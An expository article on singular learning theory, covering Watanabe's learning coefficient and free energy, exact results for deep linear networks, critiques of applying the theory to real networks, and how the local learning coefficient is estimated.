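# Singular learning theory: how the geometry of the loss relates to what neural networks learn and how they learn it

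## What singular learning theory claims

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how a model learns from data when many different parameter settings give the same predictions, a case that the standard theorems of statistics exclude. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed it from about 2001 as a theory of Bayesian learning. The theory applies to neural networks, and since about 2020 a small group of mathematicians and AI safety researchers has tried to use it to explain what trained networks learn and in what order.

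### Weights, loss and two ways of learning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A toy network has a few dozen of them and a large language model has billions. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next word. The loss measures how poor those outputs are. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, averaged over many examples, so lower is better. Every setting of the weights has a loss, which can be pictured as a height above a plain of all possible settings. The resulting surface is called the loss landscape.

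Training moves one point through that landscape. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), draws a small random batch of examples, computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss on that batch, applies it, and repeats with a new batch. Where the point ends up depends on where it started, the random batches, and choices such as the step size.

Bayesian learning moves no point. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and multiplies the prior weight of each setting by the probability which that setting gave to the data. After rescaling so that the total is one, the result is the posterior. Write L_n(w) for the average loss of the setting w on n examples, and φ(w) for the prior. The posterior at w is then proportional to

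exp(−n L_n(w)) · φ(w).

Small differences in average loss lead to large differences in posterior density as the number of examples grows. If one parameter setting has an average loss 0.01 higher than another's, a thousand examples reduce its posterior density relative to the other by a factor of about 22,000.

The theorems of singular learning theory are about the Bayesian posterior, but in practice neural networks are trained with SGD or a variant of it. Using the theorems to draw conclusions about a trained network therefore requires assuming that SGD ends up roughly where the posterior has most of its mass.

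### What makes a model singular

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures, to second order, how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in the parameters. It is positive definite when a change in any direction has an effect. Fitting a straight line to scattered points is regular because changing the slope or the intercept moves the line.

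Neural networks fail both requirements. A neuron of the common ReLU type passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights leading into it and halving all the weights leading out doesn't change what the network computes. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can have any value, because nothing downstream receives the result.

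Of these two kinds of freedom, the rescaling symmetry is the boring one, Daniel Murfet told the interviewer Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet is a mathematician at the University of Melbourne whose group has done much of the work on networks. The symmetry is a generic feature of the architecture, and if it were the only freedom, nobody would need a new theory. The interesting kind varies from place to place, so one solution to a task may leave many more directions open than another. The theory describes how Bayesian learning trades that difference against accuracy.

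Many older models are also singular. Watanabe lists mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and several others, and gives the rule of thumb that a model with layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular.

The classical theory fails for singular models because it approximates the posterior by a Gaussian. For a regular model with d parameters, the posterior after many examples n is close to a Gaussian centered on the best setting, with a width of order 1/√n in each direction. It therefore fills a share of the prior proportional to n^(−d/2). Taking minus the logarithm of that share gives (d/2) log n, the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between models. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online exposition of singular learning theory, shows that the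 Gaussian integral has the determinant of the Fisher information in its denominator. If the model has a flat direction, the posterior is not Gaussian in that direction, the determinant is zero, and the formula is undefined.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's replacement for the parameter count rests on volume. Let K(w) be the excess loss of a setting: its expected loss over the whole data distribution, minus the lowest expected loss that any setting reaches. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume, as the prior measures it, of all the settings with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε goes to zero this volume follows the law

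V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, so near-optimal settings are plentiful. Algebraic geometers already called λ the real log canonical threshold, and much of the literature uses the abbreviation RLCT.

Small cases need no more than school geometry.

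Suppose the excess loss is a quadratic bowl, K = w₁² + … + w_d². The parameter settings with excess loss at most ε form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2 and m = 1, which agrees with the classical penalty.

With a single weight and K = w⁴, the condition w⁴ ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4). So λ = 1/4, half the value for a quadratic in one variable.

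With two weights and K = (u + v)², the loss is zero along the line u = −v. The near-optimal settings form a strip around that line with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. In the coordinates s = u + v and t = u − v, the loss is s² and doesn't depend on t.

When K = u²v², an example Levine (2026) also uses in *Math for AI safety*, the loss is zero on both axes. The near-optimal settings, those with |uv| ≤ √ε, form a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre. Inside the square where u and v range from −1 to 1, the cross has area 2√ε · log(1/ε) + 4√ε. The power of ε is still 1/2, but a logarithm now multiplies it, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

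Counting the directions in which the loss curves upward, using the matrix of second derivatives at the minimum (the Hessian), cannot always replace measuring volumes. Half that count is the right answer for the bowl and for (u + v)². For w⁴ it gives zero, because the second derivative vanishes at the minimum. This is wrong, since zero effective dimensions would mean that the weight has no influence on the loss. The count is also zero at the origin of u²v². Moving along either axis there leaves the loss unchanged, but moving along both at once raises it, and no count of flat directions can express that.

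The same trouble arises in an example from Watanabe, a small neural network with three weights whose excess loss is K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. K is zero on two lines, the a-axis and the b-axis, which cross at the origin. Only one direction is curved at the origin, so counting curved directions gives 1/2. The lines leave two dimensions over, so counting those gives 1. Watanabe's calculation gives 3/4. At a point on the a-axis away from the origin, K grows quadratically in one direction away from the line, which contributes 1/2, and quartically in another, which contributes 1/4.

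| Excess loss | Weights | Half the number of curved directions | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + … + w_d² | d | d/2 | d/2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| u²v², at the origin | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, at the origin | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The differences in volume are large. Suppose two weights, u and v, each range from −1 to 1, so the possible settings form a square of area 4. The region where the loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum has an area of about 0.0003 for the bowl u² + v², 0.04 for the strip (u + v)² and 0.22 for the cross u²v². A point chosen uniformly at random from the square is therefore about 700 times as likely to be near-optimal for the cross as for the bowl.

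For harder functions, the main tool is a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which any analytic function looks, near a singular point, like a product of powers of the coordinates, as u²v² already does. One can then read λ off the exponents. The theorem also implies that λ is always rational. As long as the prior is positive at the best settings, λ never exceeds d/2. Finding the right coordinates by hand is feasible for small models and a few special families, but not for a language model.

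So far λ has described a whole model. To measure the particular solution a trained network reached, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduce the local learning coefficient, or LLC, in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The LLC is the exponent in the same volume law, applied inside a small ball around a single local minimum. (The coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among its best parameter settings.) They interpret the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error near the minimum. A rough description of the weights is therefore enough to specify a solution with a low LLC.

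Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth and invertible change of coordinates. A neural network has many equivalent descriptions, and measures of flatness based on the Hessian can change when the weights are simply rescaled. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum. Levine points out that at a saddle some directions lead downhill, so the volume does not shrink to zero, and that the right definition there is an open problem. Researchers nevertheless estimate the LLC throughout training, by sampling weights near the current solution, with no guarantee that it is a local minimum.

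### Free energy

The learning coefficient matters to Bayesian learning because it controls the free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the total weight that the posterior gives to a region before normalisation:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

with the integral running over the region. A low free energy means a large share of the posterior. Taken over the whole weight space, the integral is the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gave to the entire data set, so F_n is also a score for how well the model predicted the data. Watanabe's central theorem states how it grows with the number of samples:

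F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random remainder.

The term n L_n(w₀) is the total loss on the data at a best setting w₀. It measures fit and grows in proportion to n. The term λ log n is the penalty for complexity and replaces the (d/2) log n in the classical formula. The log log n term vanishes when m = 1 and is small otherwise. At a million samples, log n is about 14 and log log n is less than 3.

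The λ log n term comes from the volume of settings with small excess loss. A setting keeps appreciable posterior weight only if its excess loss K is at most about 1/n, because exp(−nK) is tiny for anything worse. So the integral is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is n^(−λ) times a power of log n by the volume law. Taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. This sketch ignores the random fluctuations of the loss on n examples around the expected loss, which are the hard part. Watanabe's proof uses Hironaka's coordinates to control them.

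*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives another way to understand the two main terms, using an identity that is exact at every n. The free energy equals the training loss, summed over the samples and averaged over the posterior, plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. This divergence is the complexity term, and it measures how far the data moved the learner's beliefs. It is small when near-optimal settings have a good share of the prior probability.

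### A simpler solution against a more accurate one

Under certain conditions, the same expansion holds for a region around one local minimum, with that minimum's own loss and LLC, so it can be used to compare two regions of a single model. Watanabe's 2009 textbook already contains this idea, which the later literature calls internal model selection. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the regions where the posterior concentrates "internal models", and describes Bayesian learning as selection between them as the data set grows.

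The derivation takes two lines. Let region U surround a simple but less accurate solution u, and region V a more complex and more accurate solution v. The ratio of their posterior probabilities is the ratio of their integrals, so the logarithm of the odds is the difference of their free energies. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, drop the lower-order terms and obtain

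log odds of U over V ≈ (λ(v) − λ(u)) · log n − (L(u) − L(v)) · n.

The advantage of simplicity grows like log n, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows like n. A simpler but less accurate solution can therefore be favored at small n, but a more accurate one is eventually favored as n grows. The switch happens when n / log n equals the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss.

For example, if the accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 5, the change comes at n / log n = 500, or n ≈ 4,200. After 1,000 samples, the simple region has a complexity advantage of 34.5 and an accuracy disadvantage of 10, so the odds in its favour are e^24.5, more than ten billion to one. After 10,000 samples, the advantage is 46 and the disadvantage is 100, so the simple region has almost no posterior mass. The odds shift quickly, from ten to one in favour of the simple region at about 3,900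 samples to ten to one against it at about 4,430. The theory describes a phase transition as this kind of shift, in which posterior mass moves from one solution to the other without passing through those in between.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues care about this because of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Suppose U is a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples and V is the behaviour the designers intended. Even if the intended behaviour is the unique best solution, a Bayesian learner with too few samples will settle on the shortcut.

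Watanabe's theorem establishes only part of this. It implies that, in the limit of infinite data, a region with lower loss dominates one with higher loss whatever their coefficients, and that between regions of equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient dominates. It does not establish the crossover at 4,200 samples, which comes from applying a limiting formula at a finite n and ignoring remainders of unknown size. If the remainders of the two regions differed by 5, the crossover would move by nearly 600 samples. Murfet acknowledged to Filan that unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions, even in toy systems, so experiments were needed to check whether they happen.

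The theorem also assumes that near the best settings the variance of the log-likelihood ratio stays in proportion to its mean, a condition called "relatively finite variance". Watanabe notes that this holds automatically if the model can represent the truth exactly or is regular, and that it can fail otherwise. The simple region U in the example is inaccurate by construction, so if it is also degenerate, the condition is not automatic and one has to check it or assume it. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

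### Generalisation error, and the conditions on the theorem

The learning coefficient also governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts new examples. The learner here predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, and its generalisation error G_n is the divergence between the true distribution and that averaged prediction. For large n its expected value is

E[G_n] ≈ λ / n.

The appendix of *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches the argument. The free energy is the accumulated loss from predicting the samples one after another, so the increase from F_n to F_(n+1) is the loss on the next sample. The expected increase, minus the loss that no predictor could avoid, is the generalisation error. The term λ log n increases by about λ / n when n goes up by one.

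A regular model with 200 parameters has λ = 100, which gives an expected error of 0.01 after 10,000 samples. A singular model with the same number of parameters and λ = 30 would have an expected error of 0.003. Unlike classical parameter counting, the theory offers a reason why a model with very many parameters need not predict badly. However, the formula λ / n applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. As Levine stresses, two parameter settings can have the same training loss but work by different mechanisms, and they may then behave differently on unfamiliar kinds of input.

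The conditions behind both results are these:

- The samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The parameters form a closed and bounded set of fixed dimension d, and the number of samples goes to infinity while d stays put.
- The log-likelihood ratio, and with it the loss, is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point.
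- The prior is positive at the best settings, and the variance condition holds.

For the λ / n result in the form above, the model must also be able to represent the true distribution exactly.

Modern practice fits several of these conditions poorly. Developers enlarge models and data sets together, whereas the theory lets the number of samples n go to infinity while the number of parameters d stays fixed. Consecutive words of a text are far from independent, though one can treat whole documents as the samples. The ReLU function is not analytic, because it has a corner at zero. Lau and colleagues reply that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many can be relaxed case by case. That is fair, but anyone who applies the theory to a large network still has no theorem that covers it.

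### From Watanabe's theorems to the four-part correspondence

Watanabe dates the first form of his free energy result to 1999 and 2001, and he published a textbook on the theory, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, in 2009. Other researchers calculated learning coefficients for particular models, such as Bayesian networks, but Murfet told Filan that hardly anyone outside Watanabe's group had studied in depth how Bayesian learning proceeds in singular models. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Susan Wei, Murfet and colleagues argued for applying the theory to neural networks, and the LLC followed in 2023. By then the work had become linked to AI safety research, partly through the organisation Timaeus. This line of research is called developmental interpretability, the attempt to understand a network by following how its parts form during training.

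The broadest claim of this programme goes well beyond Watanabe's theorems. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, propose a correspondence between four kinds of structure:

- structure in the data, the patterns and regularities that exist independently of any model, such as brackets that open and close;
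- geometric structure, the shape of the level sets of the loss, with the learning coefficient as its main measure;
- structure in the learning process, such as the stages of training and the order in which abilities appear;
- computational structure inside the model, the components and circuits that carry out the work.

The researchers model their idea on the dualities of mathematics and physics, where matching two unlike things has often explained both. Their correspondence would link patterns in the data to components of the network, through changes in the geometry of the loss at particular times in training. They claim only to have begun establishing this correspondence, for transformers (the architecture of today's language models) with two layers and a simplified design.

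Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe this relationship as a causal chain, which they call the S4 correspondence. Structure in the data shapes the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training builds the structure inside the model that determines how it generalises. In their account, the chain matters for alignment because most current methods work by choosing the training data, while developers care about the model's behaviour at the other end. Nobody understands the links between the two well enough to know what a given choice of data will produce.

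Some of these links are much more certain than others. The data influence the geometry by definition, since the loss is an average over the data distribution and λ depends on the loss. The claim that a recognisable pattern in the data leaves a recognisable trace in the geometry is a hypothesis, and researchers have to test it separately for each pattern.

The claim that the geometry governs learning is a theorem for the Bayesian posterior, when the theory's conditions hold, but a hypothesis for SGD. All the main proponents say so. Lau and colleagues write that the LLC's role in what a learner favours is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, and that they "suspect" it extends to SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD does not necessarily find the settings that are most probable under the posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, from November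 2026, still says only that "it is argued" that the theory can serve as a framework for deep learning.

The step from geometry to the algorithm inside the network has the least mathematical support. The LLC is a single number, so two different algorithms can have the same value, and it is also disputed whether a low value means a simple function. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) acknowledges that geometric measurements alone cannot show which computation a change reflects. They must be compared with an independent account of the mechanism, which is not available in advance for a pretrained language model. The most informative tests therefore use systems small enough for researchers to know the mechanism beforehand.

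## Deep linear networks, whose geometry can be calculated

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear step between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so the whole network multiplies the input by the product of those matrices. At any depth it can compute only linear functions, and for practical use a single matrix would be enough. Researchers study the deep version because its loss is a complicated function of the separate matrices, but they can still calculate its learning coefficient exactly.

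### The solutions of a matrix equation

Take two layers with weight matrices A and B, and suppose the data come from a target matrix T plus random noise. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, and the noise also has variance one, the excess loss is

K(A, B) = ½ ‖AB − T‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of AB and those of T. The best settings are all the pairs of matrices whose product is T.

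The smallest case has two layers with one weight each, u and v, so K = ½(uv − t)², where t is the target. If t is zero, the solutions form the same cross as for u²v² in the previous section. If t is any other number, they form a hyperbola, which is smooth and has no crossing point. For this architecture, the target alone therefore determines whether the set of solutions has a singular point. The coefficient λ is 1/2 in both cases, but the multiplicity m is 2 when t is zero and 1 otherwise.

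For larger matrices, only the target's rank matters. Every matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, by factors called its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

Two 4×4 matrices contain 32 weights, while their product has 16 entries. For any invertible matrix G, the pair AG and G⁻¹B has the same product as A and B. G has 16 entries, so there is a 16-dimensional family of equivalent solutions. Murfet called this kind of symmetry boring, because it comes with the architecture and exists for every target. When T has rank 4, A and B must both be invertible, and the choice of G is the only freedom.

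When T is zero, the solution set is much larger. Then AB = 0, so A sends every column of B to zero. The matrices A of rank k form a set of dimension k(8 − k), and for each one, each of the four columns of B has 4 − k free parameters. The solutions where A has rank k therefore have dimension 16 + 4k − k², which is 16, 19, 20, 19 and 16 as k goes from 0 to 4. The full solution set is a union of intersecting pieces of different dimensions, and on most of the largest piece both matrices have rank 2.

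So the LLC varies even among exact solutions. If A is invertible and B is zero, K grows quadratically in all 16 entries of B, and the LLC is 8. At a typical point of the 20-dimensional piece, K grows quadratically in the remaining 12 directions, and the LLC is 6. Since both solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula implies that the posterior puts more probability near the second, by a factor that grows like n².

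### The exact coefficient

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the coefficient for all two-layer linear networks in 2005. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Hayashi, 2020) uses their result to find the coefficient of a topic model, which sorts the words in a collection of documents into topics. The topic model's coefficient equals the coefficient of the matrix product minus half the number of documents.

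Let the network have N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, and let the target have rank r. The formula has four cases:

- If M + H < N + r, then λ = (MH + Nr − Hr)/2.
- If N + H < M + r, then λ = (NH + Mr − Hr)/2.
- If M + N < H + r, then λ = MN/2.
- Otherwise, λ = [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8, with an extra 1/8 when M + N + H + r is odd.

The multiplicity is 2 when the extra 1/8 appears and 1 in all other cases.

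For two 4×4 matrices, the last case applies and simplifies to (4 + r)(12 − r)/8, plus 1/8 when r is odd. At rank 2, this is 6 · 10/8 = 7.5.

| Rank of the target | Dimension of the solution set | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 1 |

A regular model with 32 parameters would have λ = 16. The symmetry present for every target halves this to 8, and a low-rank target lowers it by at most another 2. With 1,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would have an expected error of about 0.006 on the zero target and 0.008 on a full-rank target, compared with 0.016 for the regular model.

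Extra hidden units add little to λ. In a network with four inputs and four outputs, λ is 8 for every rank if the hidden layer has eight or more units, even when it has a thousand units and the network has 8,000 weights.

Aoyagi later extended the result to any number of layers. The general formula subtracts r from the width of every layer and then uses only the narrowest layers. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates the formula and adapts it to networks with bias terms, which add half the number of outputs to the learning coefficient.

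The general formula is hard to read, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) prove in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that λ is half the codimension of the solution set. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set's largest piece. This matches the table at rank 0, where (32 − 20)/2 = 6. They also prove that reordering the layer widths does not change the codimension of the set of matrices whose product is zero. For example, networks with widths 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 2 have 10 and 12 weights respectively, but λ = 2 for both when the target is zero.

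Depth has surprisingly little effect on the learning coefficient λ. If every matrix is 4×4 and the target is zero, the formula gives λ = 8 for one layer, 6 for two, 5.5 for three, and 5 for four or more. A network of 100 such layers has 1,600 weights, so its coefficient would be 800 if it were a regular model, but it is 5.

For a general loss function, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. In Watanabe's three-weight example, the bound is 1 and the true value is 3/4. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because their λ equals this bound. These networks therefore can't be used to test the part of the theory that goes beyond counting the dimensions of the solution set. But λ is known exactly even for large linear networks, so Lau and colleagues could check their LLC estimator on networks with up to 100 million parameters.

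### Larger singular values are learned first

Gradient descent fits a deep linear network in stages. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for its training in 2014, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, very small steps, and starting weights that line up with the directions of the target.

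Under these conditions the network splits into independent modes, one for each singular value s of the target. In a two-layer network a mode has a strength a in the first layer and b in the second, and its contribution to the output is u = ab. The gradient changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and u obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is small, because each layer's gradient contains the strength of the other layer as a factor. It then speeds up and levels off at s. Solving the equation gives the time the mode takes to go from a starting strength u₀ to a later strength u₁:

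t = (τ/2s) · log[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ].

Suppose the target has two modes, with singular values 4 and 1, and both start at strength 0.001. The strong mode reaches half its final strength at 1.04τ and the weak mode at 3.45τ. When the strong mode is 99 per cent complete, at 1.61τ, the weak one has reached only 2.4 per cent of its final strength. By then the excess loss has fallen from 8.5 to 0.48. It stays above 0.4 until about 2.38τ and then drops towards zero, so a graph of the loss looks like a staircase.

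A single matrix trained on the same data shows no such steps. Each of its modes approaches its target at the rate (s − u)/τ, so at any time all modes have covered the same fraction of the distance to their targets. The steps therefore require both unequal singular values in the data and a product of layers.

During the plateau, the weights are near a critical point, where the gradient is zero. At this point the network has learned the strong mode, but a = b = 0 for the weak one. The point is a saddle because raising a and b together lowers the loss.

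### Which links of the correspondence are proved

All four parts of the proposed correspondence appear in this model. The structure in the data is the target's rank and singular values. The geometry is the solution set and its learning coefficient. The learning process is the sequence of stages. The internal structure of the trained network is a separate channel through the hidden layer for each mode.

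In deep linear networks, a theorem shows how the data determine the geometry of the loss and gives exact values. The data also provably determine the order of learning, provided that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's conditions hold. The target determines the internal structure too, but only up to a symmetry. An invertible matrix G can mix the hidden units without changing the function the network computes, so a single unit has no fixed meaning.

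No theorem for deep linear networks connects the geometry to the course of training, the link that matters most to the research programme. λ depends on the rank of the target but not on the sizes of its singular values. A 4×4 target with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1 has λ = 8, and so does one with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2. Gradient descent learns the first target's modes one after another, but it learns the second target's modes all at once if they start at equal strengths. The learning time also depends on the starting strength u₀, which has no counterpart in the Bayesian formula.

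A Bayesian learner also picks up the larger modes first. Leaving out a mode of size s raises the loss by s²/2 per example, so the learner cannot distinguish the mode from zero until n is well above 1/s². The training time of gradient descent grows roughly like 1/s. The two orders agree because both depend on s, so their agreement does not show that λ influences gradient descent.

Each row of the table of coefficients belongs to a different target, and hence to a different loss function, so the rise in λ from 6 to 8 as the rank of the product goes from 0 to 4 does not describe the course of a single training run. The plateaus of a single run are saddles, where the LLC is not defined.

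### How far exact results reach in nonlinear networks

Few exact coefficients are known for networks with nonlinear units. Aoyagi analyzes three-layer ReLU networks (input, one hidden layer and output) by dividing the input space into regions. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, so the network is linear there.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for smooth activation functions. Take a tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden units, and let the target be the zero function. When the network's output is expanded in powers of the input x, the coefficient of each odd power p is proportional to the sum of aᵢbᵢᵖ over the hidden units, where bᵢ is a unit's input weight and aᵢ its output weight. All these sums have to be near zero for the network to fit the target. To calculate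 the bound at the solution where all weights are zero, start with H, the number of input weights, and subtract the odd powers 1, 3, 5 and so on in order, until what remains is smaller than the next power. The bound is half the sum of two numbers, the count of powers subtracted and the remainder divided by the next power.

With 100 hidden units, the bound is half the number of terms of the sequence 1, 3, 5, … that fit into a sum of 100. The first ten terms, up to 19, add up to exactly 100, so the bound is 5 for a network with 200 weights. If the activation function is eˣ − 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, …. The first 13 terms add up to 91, and the remaining 9 is about 0.6 of the next term, so the count is 13.6 and the bound is about 6.8. In both cases the bound equals the exact value, which Aoyagi had already found for networks with one input.

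With more inputs, the bound can be too high. Kurumadani tests it on the linear network, where the exact answer is known. For two d×d matrices and a target of zero, the bound is d²/2, while the true coefficient for even d is 3d²/8. When d = 4, the bound is 8 and the true coefficient is 6. The method covers only part of the neighbourhood of the solution and can miss the most degenerate directions. It also requires the target to be zero if the activation function is a polynomial. Kurumadani leaves deeper networks to future work.

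*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives exact values of the learning coefficient λ for networks of any depth whose units raise their input to a fixed power. For a typical target, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetry group. It is lower at special targets. In the simplest example, a network that computes b(ax)ᵖ, λ is 1/2 for every nonzero target the network can represent and 1/(2p) when the target is zero.

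### The objection that real networks are not in the singular limit

If low coefficients occur only at special targets, a real network may never encounter such a target. Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) generalizes this objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorem and agrees that, for any fixed network, it correctly describes Bayesian learning once there is enough data, but questions whether that regime is relevant to the networks people train.

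Part of the objection is that the theorem requires an exact singularity. Adding a tiny random matrix to a 4×4 target of rank 1 raises its rank to 4. However small the addition, the coefficient jumps from 7 to 8, and only the boring symmetry is left. Vaintrob expects such imperfections everywhere in real networks, for instance where smooth units only approximate a polynomial or a computer stores numbers with limited precision. More data doesn't remove them, so the loss with infinite data should be nonsingular, apart from symmetries of the architecture.

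The theorem also holds only in the limit of infinite data for a network of fixed size. Vaintrob argues that, in the worst case, the sample size needed to guarantee the prediction is exponential in some power of the number of weights. For realistic models, the theory would then be "true but boring".

Vaintrob grants that worst cases often don't arise in practice, and so turns to two examples. The first is a mean-field account of networks that learn modular addition. The second, which Vaintrob finds particularly damning, is the two-layer linear network. Engineers often approximate a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones, a technique known as LoRA. Learning the two thinner matrices is the problem discussed in this section, with the large matrix as the target.

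The exact Bayesian answer depends only on the target's singular values. In trained networks, most of these roughly follow a power law: the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Applying singular learning theory requires choosing a cutoff, treating the singular values below it as zero, and assuming that those above it are large enough for the data to resolve clearly. A power law has no gap at which to put the cutoff. With 1,000 singular values and α = 0.4, the hundredth and the next are both about 0.158 times the largest. The smallest 900 together make up 47 per cent of the sum of squares, so they are not negligible. According to Vaintrob, the theory's prediction here gets even the power with which the free energy grows wrong.

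Vaintrob states this last result without publishing the calculation, and mentions possible ways around it, such as the part of the spectrum that does not follow the power law. The Aoyagi–Watanabe formula also limits the error from a wrong cutoff. For two square d×d matrices, λ lies between about 3d²/8 and d²/2 whatever the rank, so a wrong cutoff can change it by at most a third. But the free energy formula also has a remainder, which the theorem bounds only for a fixed network. In the regular case, this remainder includes a contribution from the curvature in every direction, so it grows with the number of weights. At realistic sample sizes, it can be comparable to the λ log n term. The objection is serious even without Vaintrob's calculation, because the spectrum has no gap.

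The best reply is that a singularity that has vanished can still govern learning at the sample sizes used in practice. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, points out that for a regular model close to a singular one, the classical formula becomes meaningful only when the sample size n is very large, while the theory of the nearby singular model works at much smaller n.

A single weight with the loss K = w⁴ + 0.0001w² shows how. The second derivative at the minimum is positive, so λ is strictly 1/2, not the 1/4 that w⁴ alone would give. But the exponent that describes how fast the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of one in a million, which corresponds to about a million samples, the exponent is 0.26. It approaches 1/2 only when the tolerance is far below 10⁻⁸. A researcher with a million samples would therefore predict the learner's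 behaviour much better with the singular exponent of 1/4 than with the strictly correct 1/2.

This reply works well when the target is close to one singular target and far from the others. With a power-law spectrum, the exponent keeps changing as the data grow, and no single singular model describes it. The exponent at a given tolerance is still a good measure of complexity at that scale, but it is no longer the learning coefficient of Watanabe's theorem. Pepin Lehalleur similarly notes that the estimated LLC seems to behave as a consistent measure of complexity even away from exact minima, and he calls the reason for this a "mystery".

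There is little disagreement about the experiments themselves. Vaintrob calls the empirical work done under the name of singular learning theory very good, including the results on attention heads and on changes to the training data. But Vaintrob thinks these experiments measure thermodynamic quantities, such as free energy and heat capacity, which make sense for any Bayesian learner whether or not a singularity is nearby. If that is right, a low measured LLC still means that many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well, but Watanabe's theorem no longer explains why.

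## How the learning coefficient is estimated

Researchers can calculate the learning coefficient only for deep linear networks and a few other families of models. For other networks, they estimate it by moving the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Nearly all the experiments on nonlinear networks rely on this estimate.

### From the free energy to an average loss

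Solving the free energy formula for λ, without the log log term, gives λ ≈ (F_n − n L_n(w*)) / log n, where w* is the trained solution and F_n is the free energy of a small region around it. The loss at w* is easy to compute, but F_n is hard to compute because it requires integrating over every weight in the network.

The way around this is to give the data less influence. Multiply the exponent of the posterior by a number β, the inverse temperature, so that the density becomes proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w)) φ(w). This is the tempered posterior. A smaller β lets it spread further from the best settings. The volume argument for the free energy still applies, with nβ in place of n:

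F(β) ≈ nβ L_n(w*) + λ log(nβ).

Now differentiate with respect to β. The exact integral gives the average of n L_n(w) over the tempered posterior, and the approximation gives n L_n(w*) + λ/β. Setting the two equal and solving for λ gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ),

where E is the average over the tempered posterior near w*.

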